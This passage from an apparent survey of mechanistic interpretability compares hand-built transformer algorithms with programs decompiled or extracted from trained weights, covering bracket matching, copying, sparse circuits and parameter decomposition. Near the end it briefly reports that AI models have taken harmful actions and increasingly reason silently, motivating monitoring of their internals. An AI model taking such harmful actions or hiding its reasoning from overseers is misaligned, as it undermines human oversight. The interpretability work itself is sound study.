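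Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already solved the challenge, arguing that most of the computation happens in the embeddings as the attention layer combines them. Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, tried to explain more detail by writing a transformer himself during a weekend hackathon. He supposed that the network stores y as a plain number and, for each x, the values of y at which the label changes. For x = 40, the label is 0 up to y = 64 and 1 from y = 65. The embedding of 40 therefore stores 64.5, and the sign of y − 64.5 gives the label.

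Rows with more than one change need more of these numbers. Goldstein used 26 numbers for each x and one for y, with two attention heads to bring them together and 26 neurons to subtract and compare. He also had to add an unforeseen rule that gives some colour changes priority over others. The finished transformer labels all 12,769 pairs correctly.

That differs from the trained network, which gets some pairs wrong. A specification of the network should make the same mistakes. Goldstein suspected that the trained network stores y less evenly than his construction does, so he added noise to his embedding of y. His construction then made errors near the edges, as the trained network does, but not always in the same places. He considered the result mixed.

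Goldstein also trained a linear probe on each network's residual stream after the attention step, to see how much of that network's output could already be read there. The score was 85.2% for the trained network and 75.5% for his hand-built one. His network's score rose to 84.0% after he changed the signs with which it combines x and y. The closer score is weak evidence of a match, because networks that work differently could easily get similar scores, and he had revised his network after seeing the first result. He also tested the probes on the same data he had fitted them to. He ended up slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

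### What made a match possible

The task for Casper's network has almost no symmetry. Each row needs its own numbers, so a specification has hundreds of separate entries, and the task doesn't favor any one way of storing them. In the three successful cases, symmetry determines most of the weights. Rotating one curve detector gives the next. In modular addition, adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged, and waves are a natural way to store the numbers because such a shift changes only the phase of the waves. In the regression experiment, the distribution of inputs stays the same when coordinates are swapped or their signs are flipped. The two weight products have 242 entries, and the construction sets all of them with one learning rate.

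Symmetry doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns, though. The clock and pizza algorithms both solve modular addition using the same circles, and which one a network learned depended on the operations available to it. Architectures that allowed more freedom produced a wider range of solutions. The hand constructions most closely matched networks with very few options, such as those with one layer of linear attention or one hidden layer that squares its inputs.

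Only the regression case has a proof that the construction is the best possible solution, so its weights can be derived before training, and training can be expected to approach them. The proof covers one layer without a softmax, and the match with trained networks began to weaken at about the point where the proof no longer applies. In the other cases, researchers arrived at the construction after studying trained networks, and a different network could have learned another solution.

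McCann's brackets also have a symmetry, since renaming the three bracket types changes none of the correct depths or validity flags. This explains why a specification can treat the types alike, but it does not determine how the network counts depth or finds a bracket's partner. A network with eight heads and 512 neurons could do both in many ways. Training a smaller network, with no more heads than the specification has roles, would make a match more likely, but that network would be less like an ordinary transformer.

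## Extracting the program from the trained weights instead

Every comparison so far began with someone proposing an algorithm. This is a problem when nobody has thought of the right one. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could test for the pizza algorithm only after they had found its formula. Decompilation doesn't need a proposed algorithm, because it simplifies the trained weights until a readable program is left.

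In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) built a decompiler for small transformers with GPT-2's design. It rewrites the network as a very long program, deletes the lines that aren't needed to produce the output, and replaces what remains with standard operations where it can.

### Rewriting the network

The target language, D-RASP, is a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention instead of true-or-false selection. Every program starts with two variables. `token` has one coordinate per vocabulary symbol, and `pos` has one per position. Each variable is 1 in a single coordinate and 0 in the rest.

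In the network, the stream at each position starts as E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the embedding matrices. Inserting this sum into the formula for attention scores splits the score between positions i and j into four terms:

```
tokenᵢᵀ (Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E) tokenⱼ     symbol to symbol
tokenᵢᵀ (Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P) posⱼ       symbol to position
posᵢᵀ   (Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E) tokenⱼ     position to symbol
posᵢᵀ   (Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P) posⱼ       position to position
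```

Each term becomes one `select` line, and the matrix in brackets is a readable table. For example, if the first table has large entries on its diagonal, the head attends to earlier copies of the current symbol. Two `aggregate` lines then use the resulting weights to average the tokens and the positions.

These tables also avoid the alignment problem that made weights hard to compare. Rotating the residual stream by R turns E into R·E and W_Q into W_Q·Rᵀ. The rotations cancel in every product, so the tables stay the same. A researcher can compare two networks table by table without searching for a rotation.

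Normalization prevents an exact translation because no fixed table can express a division that depends on the input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace the division with fixed factors, trained to keep the outputs close to the original ones. If the replacement doesn't change the outputs, the D-RASP program provably computes the same function as the transformer. In practice it changes them slightly, and decompilation fails if the change is too large.

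### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program is enormous because every route through the network gets its own variable. In a network with four layers of four heads each, a signal can bypass attention or go through one of the four heads in each layer, and then bypass the MLP or go through it. This multiplies the number of variables by 5 × 2 = 10 per layer, from 2 at the input to 2,000 after three layers. Each head in the last layer needs a `select` line for every pair of these variables, or 4 million lines per head. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

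The decompiler never writes all of them out. It first prunes whole connections between heads and MLPs, then single routes, then single `select` terms. Training determines whether to keep each part and, if not, which constant replaces it. The training objective is the KL divergence between the network and the pruned version, plus a penalty for every part kept. A larger penalty gives a shorter but less accurate program.

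The researchers measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same top answer at every position that counts. They call a decompilation successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and they keep the shortest program that reaches it. One wrong token makes the whole string count as a mismatch, so on outputs of 100 tokens, 90% match accuracy means agreement on about 99.9% of tokens if errors are independent.

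The network with 16 million lines had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning left three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selectors, the head attends evenly to everything, so `a1` holds the share of each letter. The `project` line turns these shares into scores, giving the most frequent letter the highest score. For a one-layer network trained on the same task, extraction started from 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

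In the last step, the decompiler tries to replace each table or MLP with an entry from a library. The library contains tables such as "same symbol" and "previous position", and MLP functions such as "keep only the largest value". This worked for 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. The decompiler pushes the entries of the remaining tables towards zero and whole numbers, and a person interprets the result. This step still involves some guessing, but about one table at a time instead of the whole algorithm.

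Cleaning up the program can also make it less faithful to the network. The decompiler fits new MLPs when it splits an old one by input, and it tunes the leftover tables on the task itself, stopping only if match accuracy falls too far. Both steps could favour a correct program over the one the network runs. Two of the published programs drop below the 90% threshold once library entries are in place. One for three interleaved majority votes falls from 92% to 80%, and one for counting falls from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, though, a network with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90%.

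### Copying a string without repeats

The program for copying a string of distinct symbols consists almost entirely of library operations. Leaving out its rules for special symbols, the core is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines store the previous symbol at every position. The other two look for an earlier position whose stored symbol equals the current one, and fetch the symbol there. Suppose the input is a start marker, `cat` and a separator. The network then writes the copy one symbol at a time:

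| Current symbol | Position that `s2` finds | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | `c`, which follows the start marker | `c` |
| `c` | `a`, which follows `c` | `a` |
| `a` | `t`, which follows `a` | `t` |
| `t` | the separator, which follows `t` | end marker |

The first row needs a special rule that sends the separator to the beginning of the string. The last row has no symbol left to copy, so a fixed bias towards the end marker determines the output.

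Interpretability researchers call this arrangement an induction head, and it also occurs in language models. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had already proposed that transformers use it to copy strings without repeats. Here an automatic method extracted the program from the weights, with a match accuracy of 94%. The library includes both tables the program needs, which could have biased the result. But the same diagonal patterns appeared when the researchers rounded the trained tables instead of replacing them.

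The method fails when symbols repeat. In `abac`, both `b` and `c` follow an `a`, so the head would return half of each. For strings in which only pairs of symbols are unique, the decompiler found two solutions in the same training run. At step 3,300, one head added two scores, one for matching the current symbol and one for matching the symbol before it, so only a position that met both conditions stood out. By the end of training, an MLP instead combined three neighbouring symbols into a single feature, and the head compared those features. Both versions copied almost perfectly. As with Schiffman's frequencies in modular addition, the correct specification depended on when training stopped.

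### A depth counter nobody wrote

The decompiler also worked on strings with one type of bracket and a maximum depth of four. The network sees only correctly nested strings, and at each position it predicts which symbols may come next. Its program has one head, one MLP and no information about position. The head averages the tokens evenly. After the start marker and `(()`, the marker's share is 1/4, the opening brackets' share is 1/2 and the closing bracket's is 1/4. The MLP then applies three rules to these shares:

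| Next symbol | Allowed when | After `(()` |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | opening − closing < 4 × marker | yes, 1/4 < 1 |
| `)` | opening > closing | yes, 1/2 > 1/4 |
| end | opening = closing | no |

The extracted program works in nearly the same way as McCann's hand-written depth counter, with two differences. Its head keeps the two kinds of bracket separate, and the MLP does the subtraction. The head also provides the inverse counter that McCann's version reads from the positional buffer, because the marker's share is 1 divided by the number of tokens so far.

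Extraction alone didn't produce the three rules. No library entry fitted the MLP, so the researchers fed it sample inputs and described its behaviour in inequalities. The agreement also supports only one part of McCann's specification, because the network never had to detect an error and handled only one type of bracket, so it had no families to match.

The programs for other depths are less tidy. At depth two, the head gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight, and later lines correct for it. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that many attention patterns can solve bracket tasks. At depth 12, a second MLP compensates for the first one's mistakes. For example, after a single opening bracket, one MLP lowers the score for another opening bracket and the other raises it.

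### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalized best in length, meaning the one that stayed most accurate on the longer strings.

| | Generalized in length | Of these, decompiled | Didn't generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
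| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failed algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats. This pattern supports a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. The conjecture is plausible because a short program cannot contain a separate rule for each length. It also fits Shaw and colleagues' parity program, which needs an entry for every position.

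The link between generalizing and being decompilable is weaker across training runs. The researchers trained ten networks from different seeds on each of the eight successful tasks. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority votes, two could be decompiled although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest strings.

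Networks trained from different seeds often gave the same program. The ten networks for the most frequent letter had seven different sets of remaining connections, but all gave the same program. For pairs of string-copying networks with the same connections, the corresponding tables had an average correlation of 0.94. When McCann compared raw weights, no two seeds came close to matching. The results differ partly because the tasks here were easier and partly because the extracted program leaves out everything the output doesn't need.

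### Is a failure the network's fault?

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably relies on heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They therefore don't regard the method's failures as a defect in it.

Some of their evidence supports this. They pruned the failed networks again with the original normalization in place, and most still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to length 50 but failed on longer strings, and required the program to match them only up to length 50. Three of them became decompilable, so the difficulty with those three had been reproducing their erratic answers on longer strings. The other three still had a match accuracy near zero after the change to normalization, although they solved the task at those lengths.

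Five of the networks trained on formal languages, by contrast, were 100% accurate at every length but could not be decompiled. One of them had learned brackets with a maximum depth of three. A short program for that task exists, since changing the 4 in the rules above to a 3 gives one. The network may not run that program, but the failed decompilation doesn't show that it runs a different one. Decompilation failed because fixed factors couldn't replace the normalization, and normalization can be part of a simple algorithm. In Yao and colleagues' hand-built bracket network, for example, normalization removes the effect of position from the depth. The decompiler would probably reject a trained network that used normalization in the same way.

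The researchers accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason, but they call such cases uncommon. The method failed on five of the 14 languages, which is not a small share. Theory predicts one of these failures, because that language has no program in C-RASP, a counting dialect equivalent to a large part of D-RASP. The other four failures seem at least as likely to come from the limits of the method as from a messy network.

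### Networks that convert to code

Friedman and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the transformer before training. Each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream. Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A table maps each value of the query variable to exactly one value of the key variable, and the head attends to the nearest position where the key variable has that value. Each MLP is a lookup table over two variables.

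Gradient descent can't adjust choices such as "read variable 3" directly, so training adjusts probabilities over the options and gradually sharpens them. Each choice is then fixed to its most likely option. The resulting network can be converted into a Python program that behaves identically, so there is no need to measure match accuracy.

On short inputs of 8 or 16 tokens, the method found programs with more than 99% accuracy on five of Weiss and colleagues' tasks. It reached 98.4% on a sixth and only 75.7% on the seventh, ordering symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. One exception was marking the names of people, places and organizations in news text, where the restricted network scored 76.1 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, and the ordinary one scored 70.5.

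An exact program can still be hard to understand. The one for sorting up to eight symbols is about 300 lines long. One of its heads checks for a 1 if the position is early in the string and for a 4 if it is late, and adjusts the scores for those digits accordingly. A reader can follow every line in a debugger without finding anything that resembles a sorting algorithm. By contrast, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted a five-line sorting program from an ordinary one-layer network. Its head favours the smallest number larger than the current one, and its MLP selects the number the head favours most. But this program matches its network on only 90% of inputs.

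Another approach is to train a second network to do the decompiling. This requires many pairs of programs and weights, which Tracr can generate. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* trained a transformer on randomly generated RASP programs and their compiled weights. The transformer reproduced about 30% of test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were equivalent to the original program. But it was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. It also learned only from compiled weights, which are mostly zeros in regular patterns, so there is little reason to expect it to work on trained weights.

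### Update rules read from trained weights

When every layer of a network repeats roughly the same step, the extracted program can be a formula. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted such a formula from trained weights in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. Von Oswald and colleagues had instead started from a formula, one step of gradient descent, and looked for it in trained networks.

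Their networks use linear attention and fill in the missing block D of a matrix, given the blocks A, B and C:

```
[ A  C ]
[ B  D ]        D = B A⁻¹ C  if A is invertible
```

They found that one head per layer was enough. They then merged similar weights and set small ones to zero. The weight products became almost diagonal, with only three different numbers per layer. Multiplying out such a layer gives a rule they named EAGLE:

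```
A ← A − ηρ · A AᵀA        C ← C − γρ · A AᵀC
B ← B − ηρ · B AᵀA        D ← D − γρ · B AᵀC
```

Here η is about 1, γ is about 1.9, and ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value (the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector).

The rule works because these updates never change D − BA⁻¹C, as long as A stays invertible. D starts at 0 and C shrinks towards 0, so D ends at the starting value of −BA⁻¹C, which is the missing block with its sign flipped. For example, if the blocks are single numbers with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 4, the missing number is 12. With ηρ = 0.1 and γρ = 0.2, one step gives A = 1.2, B = 3.6, C = 0.8 and D = −9.6. D − BC/A is −12 before and after the step, and D is already 80% of the way to −12.

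The update of A also brings A's singular values closer together, like the extra step in von Oswald and colleagues' GD++. Lutz and colleagues note that GD++ is the same rule when only one number is missing. They also found the same rule when they limited the size of the attention matrices and when they divided the data among several heads.

They compared the rule with the transformer after every layer, not only at the output. The average squared difference per entry stayed below 0.0006, which is much better evidence than matching answers. The two still differ in how they handle matrix size. The rule divides by the size of the current matrix, while the transformer's weights are fixed and suit the largest matrices typical in training. The rule should therefore still work on a matrix ten times larger, where the transformer should fail.

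In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify a new point from 64 labelled examples. These networks have softmax attention but no MLPs, and their weights had little visible structure. The task doesn't depend on the order of the input coordinates or the names of the classes, so the researchers trained every layer to have the same symmetries. They randomly shuffled the coordinates and the classes before each layer during training, then undid the shuffle afterwards. A network can perform well under this shuffling only if it treats all coordinates alike and all classes alike.

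The new weights were regular enough to summarize in four numbers per layer. With X for the examples' coordinates and Y for their labels, centred across classes where they are compared or averaged, each layer computes roughly

```
S = softmax(α·XXᵀ + γ·YYᵀ)
X ← X + α'·SX
Y ← Y + γ'·SY
```

Each example moves towards a weighted average of examples with similar coordinates and labels, and the point in question moves with them. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset, in contrast, would not change X.

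The researchers extracted the formula from the constrained network, so it may not describe the ordinary one. Its predictions agreed with the ordinary network's with an R² of about 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. The two kinds of network agreed more closely, with an R² above 0.98, but only after the researchers averaged the predictions of five training runs of each. They also compared how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and an ordinary and a constrained network were about as similar as two ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but clock and pizza networks give the same answers using different algorithms, so similar behaviour can't prove that the constraint preserved the algorithm.

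The formula did lead to a successful prediction. If examples drift towards their neighbours, unlabelled examples should help too, because they show where the clusters are. Lutz and colleagues trained a network on prompts with eight labelled examples and a varying number of unlabelled ones. As they added unlabelled examples, accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80%, and the weights again had the same form.

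### An algorithm that mathematicians could check

In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) derive a new algorithm from a transformer trained on the zeta map, and give a proof. The zeta map is a known one-to-one rule that turns each correctly nested string of one bracket type into another of the same length. The transformer had one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head, and was trained on all 742,900 strings with 13 pairs. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), an earlier account of the work, reports 100% accuracy in several random configurations.

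As the decoder generated the output, it first attended to the deepest parts of the input and then moved right along runs of closing brackets. It hardly ever attended to opening brackets, and blocking that attention barely affected accuracy. A linear probe on the encoder predicted the depth at each position with 84% accuracy. From these results, the researchers devised what they call the scaffolding map.

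It starts at the peaks, the opening brackets directly followed by a closing one. From each peak, one marker moves right through closing brackets and another moves left through opening ones. At each depth, from the top down, the algorithm writes out the brackets under the markers and any new peaks, reading from right to left. For `(()())`, the peaks are at positions 2 and 4:

| Depth | Positions read | Output so far |
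|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | `((` |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | `(())(` |
| 0 | 6 | `(())()` |

Huang, Jackson and Lee proved that, apart from a convention about reading direction, this gives the zeta map for strings of every length. Tests on a trained network cannot show with that much certainty that an algorithm is correct.

But the proof is about the algorithm, not the network. Any two correct procedures for the zeta map agree on every input, so the proof would hold even if the network worked in a completely different way. The researchers describe the network as running a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm. The scaffolding map reads every bracket once, so half of its readings are of opening brackets, but the decoder works almost unchanged without reading those. The researchers got the idea for the map from the network and filled in the rest themselves. That is enough for a mathematician, but the map is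 still a hypothesis about how the network works.

### Using both routes on the same network

Comparing a hand-written program with an extracted one tests both if neither was based on the other. The copying program is the best example, because theorists had published it before the decompiler found it. The depth counter is another, at least for one bracket type. GD++ and EAGLE are less independent because Lutz and colleagues knew the earlier work, but the team obtained the rule by simplifying weights rather than by fitting a formula to the network's performance.

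The two routes can also miss different things. A person may overlook an algorithm, as with the pizza algorithm, while pruning may delete a backup that the network uses on rare inputs. Swapping internal values between runs would help in both cases, because either a hand-written or an extracted program can be used to predict the results of the swaps. For the depth-three network that couldn't be decompiled, a researcher could write the obvious program by hand and test it this way.

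McCann's bracket network would be a good one to try extracting a program from, because its published rule for matching brackets is wrong and nobody has supplied the right one. The decompiler might fail, since this network also lost accuracy on strings longer than the ones it was trained on. Even a partial extraction could show whether the unexplained head in the second layer reads the nesting depth, which a correct matching rule would have to use.

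## What has been tried on language models

A person can write an algorithm for the whole of a task like brackets or modular addition. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has to continue any text it receives. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suspect that even some small networks have no short program, and a language model can hold far more heuristics. A more modest aim is to specify a single behaviour, such as choosing the right quotation mark at the end of a string in Python code. The specification has to state which inputs it covers and which parts of the model it describes. Whoever runs the test must also choose how to treat the other parts, and the result can depend on that choice.

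Some comparisons of language models do not test a specification. For instance, McCann's rotations between Pythia-70m training runs show how similar the runs are but not what they compute.

### Predicting a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol that depends on its state, then moves to a new state at random. Someone who knows all the probabilities can predict best by tracking how likely each state is and updating after every symbol. Given only a long string of symbols, ordinary language models get close to this optimum without any training on the task. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tried to find out how. They considered four kinds of algorithm:

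| Candidate | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | repeatedly re-estimates the hidden process until it fits the string |
| Spectral | turns counts of single symbols, pairs and triples into a rule for updating a belief about the state |
| Linear n-gram | lets each of the last n symbols add its own learned contribution |
| Non-linear n-gram | learns a separate prediction for every combination of the last n symbols |

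Dai and colleagues compared candidate algorithms with 12 open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 processes and strings of up to 4,096 symbols. No candidate matched the models in every case. They ruled out only Baum–Welch, which does well even on short strings, whereas the models improve gradually as the strings get longer.

For each of the other three algorithms, they show that some transformer can run it. In the n-gram constructions, the transformer collects the last n symbols at each position and performs gradient descent on the string so far, much as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. An MLP can detect a combination of symbols with one neuron, which adds up the n matching coordinates and subtracts n − 1. The result is 1 if all n symbols match. Otherwise it is at most 0, and the ReLU outputs 0. Because transformers can run all three algorithms, the constructions don't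 show which algorithm a language model uses.

Dai and colleagues compared weights in only one model, a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state process. Its output map was almost identical to one they derived from the best linear predictor over the last eight symbols. But the derivation includes a regression from the network's own hidden state to those symbols. If the network and the linear predictor give nearly the same outputs, the regression will make the two maps similar too, so the match adds little evidence beyond a comparison of outputs. This network could also memorize its one process, while a language model has to infer the process from the string.

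The evidence about internals comes mainly from Qwen-3-1.7B. Dai and colleagues ran each candidate and the model on the same string, and fitted a linear probe to read the candidate's current belief or prediction from the main directions of the model's residual stream. They then changed the stream so that the probe returned the value from a different string, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

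When the latest symbol nearly reveals the state, this worked for every candidate. When symbols are noisy and states change slowly, the linear n-gram with n = 4 had the strongest effect. A probe could also read the prediction of a bigram rule, which uses only the latest symbol, but changing that prediction did almost nothing. The best possible belief about the state could be read in the first three layers, but replacing the entire stream at the current position in those layers did not steer the answer, presumably because later layers can still gather the original string from earlier positions.

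Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate gradient descent over a finite window. The swaps are weaker evidence for this than they seem because, for the n-gram rule, they swapped its prediction for the next symbol. Changing the answer a model is about to give changes its output, however the model computed that answer. The candidate whose predictions are closest to the model's would therefore also have the largest effect, which is what they found. A better test would swap the rule's learned weights, which a probe can read fairly well in the early and late layers. Moving these weights between strings from different processes should change the model's answers in a way that depends on the rule.

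### Language models with few weights

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program. Superposition makes this difficult because each neuron contributes to several features and its role depends on the context. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid superposition by training language models at OpenAI with very few nonzero weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A single coordinate of the residual stream can also have a stable meaning in these models, because the residual stream can't be rotated without filling in most of the zeros.

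The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For every task, a pruning method searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it while all others were held at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's components badly damaged performance on the task.

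The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. This description is nearly as complete as a hand-written specification, but it covers only this task.

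Another circuit determines whether a list should end in `]` or `]]`. One head averages a feature for opening brackets evenly over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is large enough for a nested list. Unlike McCann's depth counter, this circuit doesn't correct the average for position, so a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives the same average as a flat list with 1 in 5. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close very long nested lists with `]`, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it wrongly close flat lists with `]]`. Both attacks worked, and the first also worked on the unpruned model and on ordinary models of similar ability.

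These successful predictions are the best evidence for the bracket circuit, because pruning didn't optimize for them. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also merged some redundant components of the bracket circuit by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, unlike those in the dense model Pythia-70m.

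Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some features, but don't establish that they share a circuit.

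### Circuits that misstate the computation

A researcher replicated the work on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, which look interpretable. But the pruned circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but pruning can't be relied on to explain a model's real behaviours if it also finds a small circuit for one the model doesn't have.

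Other tests compared circuits for real tasks with the full models:

| | Full model | Pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Head that carries the name's gender | attends mostly to the name | attends evenly to all words |
| A node in the first layer | positive on male names | negative on female names |
| Probability of the right pronoun when both names have the same gender | 0.81 on average | close to 0 in many runs |

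The last row concerns sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "her" because the pronoun refers to the first name. The pruning data contained only pairs of names with different genders. Choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works as well on these pairs as following the first name, and pruning often kept only this shortcut. The full model also succeeded on same-gender pairs, where this shortcut fails, so it must have used a better method.

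The replication zeroed the removed nodes, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. Normalization may also make the circuits less faithful, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and normalization then magnifies whatever signal is left. Holding the normalization factors at their original values made the circuits generalize better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

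This shows that a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough to confirm an explanation. It doesn't refute the bracket circuit, which predicted errors of the unpruned model, but Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a stricter test than fixing components at their averages.

### Splitting the weights into smaller parts

A stricter test would remove the supposedly unused parts in any combination. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning could discard both even though the model uses them. Removing only one changes the score, which exposes the mistake.

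Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this requirement into a method for decomposing an ordinary model's weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

`W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ`

Each part reads one direction V of its input and writes to one direction U, and Δ is a small remainder. The parts are trained so that only a few matter for any given token. The others must be removable, fully or partly, without changing the output, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination to remove.

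One study split the weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into parts. Outside the embedding matrices, it found 9,972 parts in use, and an average token needs 205 of them. Many respond to a recognizable kind of text. For example, one part of a key matrix responds to "it", and another to newlines. Most parts of the query and key matrices are spread across several attention heads, so a specification that gives each head one role may divide the layer in the wrong places.

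The decomposed model loses some accuracy, depending on which parts are active:

| Version | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff |

The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training. An adversarial search for a harmful combination does far more damage, with a divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but the requirement clearly holds only approximately.

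This is a derived specification, in the sense used for McCann's network, so its labels still need testing. When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", which seems optimistic given the losses above.

Another version of the method decomposes only what the model needs for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) used it to extract the 1,638 parts that the same four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these parts diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on everything else. The method had clearly isolated something specific to CSS, but 0.6 is still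 thousands of times McCann's threshold for a match.

Their most convincing test used a 12-layer model that completes `import numpy as` with `np` and `import pandas as` with `pd`. They selected two pairs of parts that seemed to store these completions and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed the first line with `pd` and the second with `np`, while its predictions elsewhere barely changed. The decomposition was not trained to support such swaps, so the experiment could have failed. However, short memorized phrases are an easy case, and the method may miss backup mechanisms.

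### The case against complete accounts

Many explanations of language models describe a simpler stand-in for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which imitates an MLP using a few active features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine how far such stand-ins can be trusted when the wording of a sentence changes. For a transcoder, their criterion is

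`|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ` in every coordinate, for every state h in a set H

The set H surrounds the internal states that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. A verifier proves an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch isn't just an artefact of a loose upper bound. Retraining one autoencoder lowered its upper bound by about 90%, but the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most active features.

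Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that complete accounts are impossible. The bounds cover one layer at a time, because the verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. H also includes mixtures of states that real sentences may never produce. And features should survive a change of synonym only if the model treats the two sentences alike, and GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. The results do count against stand-ins that researchers have checked only on ordinary text. The same technique could also bound a hand-written specification's error over a whole set of inputs, instead of sampling them.

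The practical case against seeking complete accounts is that other work may help safety sooner. For a long time, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to fully understand a network's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have taken harmful actions that need explaining now. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity. The Google DeepMind team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025). These decisions reflect what the teams consider most useful at present, and they don't show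 that full explanation can't work.

Researchers still disagree about the longer-term prospects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate orientations within the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who earlier worked on the curve detectors, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, the labels for neurons would still have to fit together into an account that someone can run.

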